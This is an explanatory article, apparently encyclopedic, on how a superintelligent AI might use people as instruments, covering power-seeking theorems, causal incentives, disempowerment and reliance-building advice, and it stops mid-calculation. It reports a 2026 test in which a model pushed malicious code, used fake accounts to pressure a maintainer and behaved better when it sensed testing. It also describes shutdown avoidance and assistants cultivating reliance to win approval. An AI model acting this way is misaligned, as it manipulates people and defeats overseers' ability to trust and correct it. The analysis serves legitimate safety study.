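# Loss of human agency under superintelligent AI: people as instruments of a system they do not direct

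## What it means for people to become instruments of an AI system

The loss of human agency under superintelligent AI is a possible outcome of AI development in which people survive but no longer direct their own affairs. Human agency is people's ability to set their own goals and act to reach them, alone or together. A very capable AI system with its own goal could take that ability away without injuring anyone, by hiring, persuading or managing people so that their daily work served its goal instead of theirs. People become instruments of the system when their actions serve a goal they neither chose nor can change.

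Even before computers existed, people feared becoming instruments of a system they did not direct. Most of the precise terms for describing this fear are recent, and they come from moral philosophy and the study of control in engineering and management.

### Goals, optimisers and misalignment

A parcel delivery company might use a computer program to plan its drivers' day. The program compares possible routes and picks the one that should yield the most deliveries. This makes it an optimiser, a system that selects actions by how far they bring about some outcome. An optimiser need not be conscious or have feelings. The program has a goal only in the sense that its choices consistently favour one outcome over others.

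Deliveries are the program's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Charged batteries are an instrumental goal, which it pursues because they help with deliveries. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against picturing instrumental goals as urges. He gives the example that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

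Now suppose the program counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans it at the door, and favours plans that produce more scans, although its owners wanted customers to receive their parcels. If drivers get through more doors by leaving boxes out in the rain, the program will plan days that leave them no time to ring the bell. The program is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or users intended.

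In an ordinary company, someone in the office sees the complaints about wet boxes and corrects the program. That remedy might not work with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking that matters, including foreseeing what the person in the office will do. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a more intelligent system in his sense is better at reaching its goal, whatever the goal is. His examples are deliberately odd, such as a system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or one that makes as many paperclips as it can. An optimiser is "alien" when it brings about an outcome people would not choose. The word may be too mild because, as Bostrom points out, a creature from another planet would have evolved and so might care about food, injury or its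 young, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

The driver is only partly an instrument. He did not choose the company's goal and cannot change it alone, but he took the job for his own reasons, and he can bargain, complain, join a union or leave. His agency lies in those options. If every employer in the country ran the same program and driving a van were the only way to earn a living, he would be much closer to being fully an instrument, though his working day might not change.

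A person can be used as an instrument without being wronged. In everyday speech, to say that someone is "just using" another person is a criticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes. Philosophers also recognise a morally neutral sense, in which a passenger uses a bus driver without harming him, and they disagree about what makes using someone wrong.

### Using people, ignoring them, keeping them, killing them

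Suppose a superintelligence with an alien goal came to run the parcel company, and then much else. It could do broadly four things with the people it found there.

A superintelligent system that people do not direct could use them. Delivery drivers, for example, would keep working if the system had no better way to get a box up four flights of stairs. It could ignore them once machines did that work more cheaply. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) allows that a system strong enough to have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger might leave people alone. It could keep them, much as a state keeps a nature reserve, either because living people were part of its goal or because getting rid of them would take too many resources. Or it could kill them, perhaps without any hostility. Bales quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's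 remark that a person is "made out of atoms" that a system may have another use for.

People become functions within an AI system when its plan depends on their actions, so that something else would have to do the work if they stopped. For example, if a system uses human drivers to deliver parcels and the drivers stop working, the parcels pile up. A system could also ignore people, keep them, or kill them for their matter, but none of these requires them to act. If the people it ignores stopped acting, its goal would be unaffected. The people it keeps are the object of its work, like animals in a reserve, and need only go on existing. Those it kills for their matter supply carbon and water, which it can take without their cooperation.

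The borders between the four are not always sharp. A system whose goal is to collect as many expressions of human approval as possible would be using people, because its goal depends on something they do and fails if they stop. Yet it might also house and feed them lavishly, and a visitor would then say that it kept them. Any of the four may also be temporary. Bales mentions that a system might control people for as long as they were useful or dangerous to it, and lose interest later.

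### Butler's servants and Wiener's cogs

Samuel Butler gave an early picture of people living on as useful servants of machines in a letter he sent to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He signed it "Cellarius", and it is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would one day do for them what intellect had done for the human race. He predicted that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

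Butler expected the machines to treat their servants well because they would depend on people to bring new machines into the world, feed them, mend them and dispose of the dead ones. This dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought very remote. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. In the same letter, he assures readers that meat-eating has, on balance, added to the happiness of farm animals. He closes by calling for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. Two years later he sent the paper a piece taking the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs of the human body with hardly any separate existence. In the preface to the revised edition of his satirical novel *Erewhon*, he recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote.

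In Butler's letter, people bind themselves to the machines step by step because each improvement serves some human interest. No machine forms a plan, and the "slaves" are ordinary workers who spend their days tending engines.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described Butler's machines as conquering mankind with "men as the subordinate organs". He thought that nobody in Butler's day could have understood how automata behave, and that the passages were figures of speech more than science. Wiener also discussed an article in *Le Monde* by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who had imagined a machine for governing that would gather data on whole populations and compute the best policy. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control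 of humanity by itself. The danger he saw was that one person or a group would use it to tighten their control over everyone else.

Wiener then extended the point from metal machines to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. When an organisation employs people "as cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, he wrote, it makes little difference that they are flesh and blood, because whatever is used as an element in a machine is an element in the machine. The first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* was blunter than the 1954 revision, which later reprints follow. In a passage that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, Wiener attacks forms of organisation in which all orders come from above and none return, and calls the book a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings".

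The missing return path is why Wiener is still relevant here. A driver who can report back to those above him, and change the plan by doing so, has some influence over the goal he works for. Without that path he is an instrument, whether a manager or a program gives the orders. Wiener's reassurance about the machines themselves has aged less well. He based it on their inability to take in the great range of possibilities in human affairs, and he was careful to say that this weakness had saved people "so far". A few pages later he added that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as its makers would have decided, a problem now called misalignment.

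### Power over people and power to act

"AI takes power from people" can mean quite different things, which Bales distinguishes using two ordinary notions of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do. The program that plans the routes has some power of this kind over the drivers. *Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things oneself, which a company gets from money, fuel and working vans.

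Whether people lose power when AI systems gain it depends on the kind of power. Gaining power over people takes power from them, at least where that power is illegitimate, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and influential, while her patients become able to do things they could not do before. The usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power to, since money, energy and technology are useful for almost any goal. An argument that people will therefore lose power must also show that a system would find it worthwhile to command people, or that in gathering its own means it would take theirs.

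Bales then names three ways in which people could end up disempowered.

*Domination* is illegitimate power to make people do what they would not otherwise do. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the players consent and the coach acts for their good. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he finds two standards in Allen. On the stricter one, power over people is domination unless its holder exercises it for their benefit. On the looser one, it is not domination if they in fact benefit. A superintelligence that paid its drivers well, for purposes of its own, would dominate them by the strict standard and perhaps not by the loose one. Bales prefers the strict standard, and would count the good pay as a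 benefit to be weighed against the domination. He also notes that some philosophers, who understand freedom as the absence of domination, count the bare ability to command as domination even if it is never used. He concentrates on power that is exercised, since a very powerful AI would almost certainly have the bare ability.

*Incapacitation* is a person's loss of the ability to build a good life for themselves, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing something they think is worth doing.

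*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. It applies to the species as a whole, and it happens if AI systems, rather than any person or group of people, determine how society develops. Bales does not dwell on an odd consequence of this definition, which is that a dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI would leave humanity enfranchised. A human would still direct civilisation, even though his subjects might have little say.

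Each of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose an AI system with a modest goal, such as delivering one city's parcels this year, hires drivers on good wages and can overrule any of them at will. By the strict standard it dominates them, but they still raise families and see their friends, and the system's goal gives it no reason to change the direction of civilisation.

Suppose a system buys or seizes one region's water and farmland to run its machines. The people who live there can no longer live decently, so they suffer incapacitation, but the system gives nobody orders, and humanity elsewhere continues to shape the future. Bales makes the general point that a system can ruin lives by taking resources, without directing any human action.

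In the remaining case, which is Bales's own, people keep Earth and run it well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody on Earth takes orders or goes hungry, but humanity has no say in most of what happens. Bales concedes that some readers will refuse to call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open because whether the word fits depends on how bad one thinks the situation is.

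Of these forms, domination is the closest to being used as an instrument, but the two are not the same. Bales gives two reasons why an AI system might seek power over people: to use their labour, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. A system that acted only for the second reason might confine people without making them work, so they would be its prisoners but not, in any useful sense, its instruments. Conversely, if people already do what suits a system, it can benefit from their work without changing anything they do. It has then exercised no power over them, even though their work serves a goal they did not choose and may be unable to change.

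Persuasion is hard to place in the scheme for a related reason. An AI system might shape people's beliefs and preferences until they direct civilisation as its goal requires, but people would still be making the decisions. Bales says in a footnote that this is not disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues, and he does not pursue it. It is a central case of people becoming instruments, because people whose wishes the system has shaped would serve its goal without being ordered to.

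### Control as setting and reaching goals

While Bales starts from what AI systems might gain, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from what people could lose in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They criticize the large literature on "loss of control" for rarely saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires.

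The qualifications exclude cases in which a person wants an outcome but does not control it. A person does not gain control by aiming to travel faster than light, which is impossible, or to win an honest lottery, which is possible but not reliable. Someone who wishes every evening for the sun to rise does not control the sunrise either, because it would happen anyway.

The paper calls whoever sets a goal an *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach it a *system*. An entity can be a person, a company, a nation or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. It can also be an AI, if the AI's behavior is sufficiently goal-directed. The paper's simplest example of a system is a thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C. Another example, a delivery company, makes the paper's four requirements for control easy to follow.

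- **Setting and resetting goals.** The company must be able to decide what it is trying to do, and to change its mind when a bridge closes or a customer goes bankrupt.
- **A working control loop.** It must sense what is going on (where the vans are), decide what to do, act, and then look again, for as long as it has the goal.
- **Requisite variety.** The term comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby and means enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. A company with one van and one route has no answer to a flood.
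- **Goal alignment.** The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, and one another. A driver who cares only about finishing early will defeat a company that has promised careful handling.

AI can damage any of these. Chin and colleagues mention recommender systems that lead users into radical politics, replacing productive goals with unproductive ones; feeds that select what people see, interfering with sensing; courts that face more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine; and an Air Canada chatbot that granted discounts against the airline's policy. None of these systems is close to superintelligent. In the courts example, judges have lost some control because they face more disturbances than they have the means to handle, even though no machine has gained control.

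This differs from what "loss of control" usually means in writing on AI, which is that people can no longer constrain an AI system, for instance because it evades their oversight. Chin and colleagues consider that an important problem, but they separate it from whether people can still get what they need and want. People can keep either ability while losing the other. The court's judges might be able to have every offending program switched off tomorrow and still be unable to try cases properly today. People might also keep what they care about, such as a dependable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system in the world. It therefore makes sense to use "loss of control" both when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems and when they can no longer reach the goals they set.

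The framework also treats the driver as both an entity, with goals about his route, his wages and his evening, and a part of the company's system, which works only if his goals fit the company's. Most people with a job are in both positions, and there is nothing sinister in that. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to someone and to some level of goal. A person can control his household but have no control over the purpose of his work. An AI system that used people might not interfere with their control over lower-level goals, such as those about their households, and might even improve it, because contented drivers are more likely to be punctual.

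A weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues leave it to context, and to whoever sets the goals, to determine which goals count as attainable and what counts as reaching them reliably. A population that has come to want only what an AI system will provide may therefore count as well in control, because its goals are modest and it reaches nearly all of them. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting the replacement of productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control. But somebody then has to judge which goals are productive, and the people whose goals have changed are badly placed to do it.

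## Why an AI with indifferent goals would make use of people

A program that plans parcel deliveries can use drivers without liking or disliking them. The usual argument that a very capable AI would make use of people starts from the same idea and doesn't depend on the AI being malicious.

1. Some very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will be indifferent to people, in that nothing that happens to a person counts for or against them.
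3. People own resources, can act in the world, and can interfere with a system's plans.
4. Influencing what people do therefore helps with almost any goal.
5. So a capable system with an indifferent goal will try to influence people.

The claim that influence helps with almost any goal is a special case of *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's thesis that a few instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the standard example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine fetching coffee also needs the café owner to let it in, so the owner's goodwill is useful to it too.

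### How well the steps hold up

Bales gives two reasons to expect systems that pursue goals. Developers may build them on purpose, because a system that can be given a goal is useful, or goals may emerge unintentionally from training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how developers turn a language model into an agent. A user supplies an objective, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the results back to the model. It is less clear how consistently such systems pursue goals. The formal arguments usually assume an agent that maximises expected utility, which means that it scores every outcome and picks the action with the best probability-weighted average score. Tarsney adopts this assumption but doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised system must fit it.

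The argument that an AI could have indifferent goals rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection, so making a system more intelligent does not make it kinder. Developers therefore have to supply the right goals, and they may fail without noticing. A small failure would not matter much. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that values green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. He argues that a dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of power, or value something else so highly that an attainable amount of it would outweigh that loss. In the second case the system is not strictly indifferent to people, since it might, for example, care a little about delivery drivers but far more about the parcels they deliver.

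People today own property, do work and can obstruct an AI's plans. Machines could make this less true by taking over the work and the property.

The generalisation to "almost any goal" has exceptions. Bales mentions a system whose only goal is to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute, and such a system has little reason to influence anyone. A system can influence a person by paying him, telling him something true, lying to him or threatening him, and the argument so far does not show which of these it would use.

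### Incentives in a diagram of causes

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check whether a particular system has a reason to influence a particular thing. It uses a diagram with one node for the system's decision, one or more for its utility (whatever it gets rewarded for), and others for the relevant variables in the world, with arrows running from causes to effects. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its influence on that variable, taken by itself, changes its expected utility. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

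A variable in a causal diagram can be a person's choice. For example, a parcel program decides whether to offer a driver a bonus for working an evening round, and its reward is the number of parcels delivered that day. The driver then works the round or goes home. One arrow runs from the offer to his choice, and another from his choice to the number of parcels. He delivers 100 parcels during the day and would deliver 40 more in the evening. He agrees to work the round nine times in ten with the bonus and three times in ten without it.

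- With the bonus, the program can expect 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136 parcels.
- Without the bonus, it can expect 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 112 parcels.

The best policy is to offer the bonus. To test for an incentive, we keep the offer in place but imagine that the driver chooses as he would have without it. Everitt and colleagues write this imagined reward as U with the subscript X_d, where X is the variable and d is the alternative decision. Here the imagined reward is 112, which differs from the actual reward of 136, so the program has an instrumental control incentive over the driver's choice. The bonus moves no parcels itself, so it helps the program only by changing what the driver does.

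If the reward is changed to count only parcels delivered before five o'clock, no path to the reward runs through the driver's evening choice any more, and the expected reward is 100 whatever he decides. The program may still disrupt his evenings by accident, but doing so doesn't increase its reward, and the definition deliberately excludes such side effects.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers. If the driver needed money so badly that he would accept nine times in ten with or without the bonus, the arrows would stay the same, but the program would have no incentive to influence him, because offering the bonus would not make him more likely to accept.

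Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. They suggest that it might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would still look for posts the user likes, but it would gain nothing by changing those preferences. This works only if the predictions reflect the user's preferences from before the system influenced them.

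In these terms, the general argument is that for almost any real-world goal, some path to the goal runs through a human choice. That seems right for any goal that needs land, electricity or permission. But the method requires knowing the causes, and nobody could draw the full diagram for a superintelligence acting in the open world. Everitt and colleagues also concede that a diagram cannot show the relative strength of incentives. And the calculation for the driver would be the same if the program had replaced the bonus with a false report that all his colleagues had agreed to work late, provided the report persuaded him equally often.

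### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a result that holds for most goals. They use a simplified world with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. In each state, the agent picks an action that takes it to another state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

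They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, given uncertainty about what its rewards will be. In the simplified version that Thorstad presents, the definition is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

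The proof is based on counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the corners does in the other four. If we know only that the agent has one of these six sets of rewards, it is more likely to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues prove the general result. If the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Fewer arrangements usually favour shutdown because its only outcome is staying shut down.

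The theorem does not mention people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad notes that they offer no extended argument for this. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and no trained system is optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists two attempts to address this limitation. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers whose objective can be swapped for another. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) argued that an agent which has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which makes the original theorem harder to apply to current models.

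### The assumed spread of goals

Tarsney reformulates the claim using fewer assumptions. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. The agent's power at any point is the range of probabilities it can give those outcomes. Because nobody knows the agent's final goals, Tarsney treats them as drawn at random. He assumes that the draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of goals, and that the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

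Under these conditions, if one branch of the tree includes every option in another branch and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger branch expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to take it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so. Staying alive usually expands its options in this way, since an agent that survives could still choose to do nothing.

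In real choices, one option rarely contains the other. Taking a job in one city, for example, generally means giving up a job in another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose.

His proof uses a choice with five possible outcomes. The agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other four equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to three in seven, which leaves the rest at one in seven each. An easily pleased agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, because the agent is then certain to be satisfied. A hard-to-please agent that wants only one outcome should raise its probability, since three in seven is better than one in four. Neither option gives more power in general. Which one an AI would probably take depends on whether AI systems tend to be easy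 or hard to please, which the three conditions don't determine.

Both results therefore depend on the assumed distribution of goals. "Most" means most of an imagined population of goals, and training does not pick goals from that population at random. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. He writes that, for all he has shown, these systems might predictably dislike seeking power, or have goals close enough to human values for their power to do no harm. But he thinks even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

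Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would greatly set back its goal. In a world of many agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for such power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI systems will do.

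Power in his sense need not leave anyone worse off. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses. Conflict begins when the parties want different things and will not give way. An AI with an alien goal would be in this kind of conflict with people. It could try to defeat them, but it could also try to make them as deferential as the friends, and then use them without a fight.

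### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's main criticism is that agents do not always pursue what would be useful for their goals. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that people who do pursue money seldom do whatever it takes to get it, and that very few seek total and permanent control of humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek such control.

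He then argues that Turner and colleagues do not show it. Their result is mostly about avoiding shutdown. That matters if a system already aims to disempower humanity, because it counters the suggestion that people could simply switch the system off. It does not explain why the system would have that aim.

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most ways of assigning rewards would favour entering it. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers could therefore easily remove the danger by adding Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, the number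 of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

His last objection is also about the spread of possible goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber. If the list also included blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal. But this does not mean he was lucky to avoid becoming one, because upbringing does not assign values by shuffling them. He expects the same to be true of an AI with reasonable training data and some capacity for moral learning.

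This seems right about shuffling. But Thorstad's comparison of training to a good upbringing assumes much of what people who worry about misalignment deny. He is also arguing against a much larger claim than that AI systems would make use of people. He would not rob a bank, but he says he very much hopes to be paid monthly, and an AI with all his scruples could still hire drivers. His criticism doesn't refute the argument that an AI would seek this ordinary kind of influence. It does weaken the argument that the AI would go on to take away people's ability to refuse, since scruples would prevent that.

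### Goals learned from human writing

Many of the standard examples of misaligned goals come from simple systems built to maximize a score. In one, an agent lost points for each tomato plant it could see going without water, so it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from such cases about systems trained to reproduce text from nearly every area of human knowledge, because these systems have also learned what people care about.

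Thorstad tried one of Russell's scenarios on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal because they have moral understanding. If they are right, the assumption that a capable AI might well have an alien goal loses much of its support.

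A model's answer to a question about tumours shows that it knows what people would condemn, but is weaker evidence of what it will do halfway through a difficult task, when an unpleasant method works. Correcting the model when it misbehaves may not solve this problem. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, power-seeking often produces results that earn reward, so punishing it where developers can see it could teach a system to do it discreetly. The human writing that models learn from also explains how to manipulate people as well as why one should not.

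### The fake accounts of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

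The test conditions were permissive, since AISI had deliberately given the model access to the open internet and turned off its cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to keep off the internet. Cyber Daily reported AISI as saying that a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers had not told the models not to manipulate people, and until then it had not been clear to them that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

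If the malicious code was a means of getting the flag, the case closely fits the causal diagram. The maintainer's choice came between the model's action and its goal, so the model had a reason to influence the maintainer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

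Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The explanation matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test may not behave well elsewhere.

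The case is weak evidence about superintelligence. The testers had given the model its goal, and nothing published about the incident suggests that it aimed at lasting power over the maintainer or anyone else. It may also have half believed that he was fictional. When AISI first disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure at what point the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. But the replays count against relying on moral understanding alone, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even though it could say that the attack would harm someone.

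### When power over people would be worth having

Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks when they would use it on people. He gives two reasons a system might want power over people: their labour is useful to it, and they pose a threat to it. Both reasons apply only if the system is capable enough to gain that power but not so capable that it no longer needs people's work or obedience, a range he calls the "Goldilocks zone".

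Bales suggests that if AI improves gradually, systems should at some point pass through the zone where they can overpower people but still need them. The zone may not exist, though, if any system able to overpower people would already be too capable to need them. Bales adds that a system might be strong in the abilities it needs to seize power and weak in others. For example, a system that could outmanoeuvre a government but not repair a pipe would have good reason to keep plumbers at work.

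Even inside the zone, force may be a poor method. Bales compares AI systems with nations, which sometimes go to war to take what another nation produces but often find it cheaper and safer to trade. People attacked by an AI would probably try to shut it down, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several powerful systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. A system facing these risks might prefer to pay people for their work.

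Bales thinks this complicates the case for disempowerment, although he notes that critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to wield power. Trade does not make people less likely to become instruments. A well-paid driver can still be an instrument, and if trade is the more efficient method, an indifferent system has a reason to treat him well for as long as it needs him.

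How far a system would go depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goal. A trading system that always prefers more money, with no limit on when or how it is made, has reason to get as much work out of people as it can. It may also consider even minor interference worth suppressing, and may want civilisation's resources directed towards its goal. A system with a modest goal has no such reasons. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop unlimited goals.

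The most radical outcomes, in which people can no longer build decent lives and humanity loses its say over the future, require much more than a capable system with the wrong goal. The case for them is strongest if AI systems far surpass people, have unlimited goals and can seize nearly everything. If AI systems fall short of any of these conditions, obstacles remain. For example, Bales suggests that if humanity kept weapons destructive enough to retaliate with, a purely selfish system might leave people the Earth and take only the rest of the galaxy. He considers the existing arguments for such extreme AI power speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

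Tarsney's result is in tension with Bales's zone. An AI is most likely to seek power when nearly absolute power is within reach, but it has the least use for people once it has that much power. It would need them most while gaining that power, when it still depended on their work and was vulnerable to their resistance. Paying or persuading them would then often be safer for the AI than forcing them.

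## Steering people through advice

An AI that can only talk still affects the world if people act on what it tells them. Some researchers have proposed making powerful AI safe by "boxing" it, or restricting it to answering questions. People would then decide whether to act on its answers or ignore them. A long-standing worry is that a persuasive system could get people to do what it cannot do itself.

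Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this worry mathematically. In his everyday example, a person starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. The person's goals have not changed, and on any single day they could have ignored the advice.

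### A model of reliance

Suppose an assistant suggests routes to one of the parcel company's drivers. Oberman writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the driver does what the assistant suggests with probability ε, and otherwise does what he would have done without it. The advice changes nothing when ε = 0, and when ε = 1 the AI acts directly through him, because it suggested every turn he makes.

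The share changes from one round to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η × (1 − ε(t))

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A plain answer has η = 0, while a flattering message that brings the driver back has a higher η. The factor 1 − ε(t) is how much reliance can still grow. If the driver follows three suggestions in ten and δ = 0.02, a message with η = 0.1 raises that share to 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.364. After a plain answer, it falls to 0.294.

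So the AI's own messages change ε. A message can make the driver more reliant even when it recommends the route he would have taken anyway, and comparing his new routes with his old ones would not reveal the change.

### What a person can still guarantee

To say what the driver loses, Oberman needs a measure of power. He does not use how well the driver's life goes, since a kind assistant might make it go very well. He uses how well the driver could make it go if the assistant sent the worst possible messages:

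W(ε) = max over the person's plans of [ min over the AI's messages of V ]

V is how good the outcome is by the person's own standards. At ε = 0 the worst messages have no effect, so the driver can secure everything he could have alone. At ε = 1 his own plan never takes effect. Oberman proves that W never rises as ε rises, whatever the person wants, provided the AI can recommend anything the person could have done unaided. He also proves that the loss is at most proportional to ε, so an AI has to gain influence before it can take control away.

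Measuring power by the worst case is a moral choice as well as a mathematical one. It follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in counting the ability to interfere with people even if that ability is never used. Bales largely sets this aside. By Oberman's measure, an assistant that always recommends what the driver would have chosen still reduces the outcomes he can guarantee, because he could not resist if its recommendations changed.

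The model requires only one narrow goal, earning approval, and unlike the power-seeking theorems, it assumes nothing about the spread of possible goals.

### Why a patient AI invests in reliance

In Oberman's example, a person chooses in every round between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. On their own, they would always choose the hard task. The AI recommends the easy one, although it is rewarded only for the person's approval and not for which task they do. Part of that approval depends on how much the person likes the message. The rest (α × ε) depends on how much they already defer to the AI, because people who defer to an assistant question it less and rate it higher.

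The AI can send its best answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful message that lowers current approval by c and raises ε. In this example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The discount factor is 0.95, so each round of delay multiplies the weight given to approval by 0.95.

- One reliance-building message, sent when ε = 0, costs 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01.
- Reliance does not fade here, so the AI collects an extra 0.01 of approval in every later round.
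- All later rounds together count for 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19 times a present one, so the message returns 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, nearly twice its cost.

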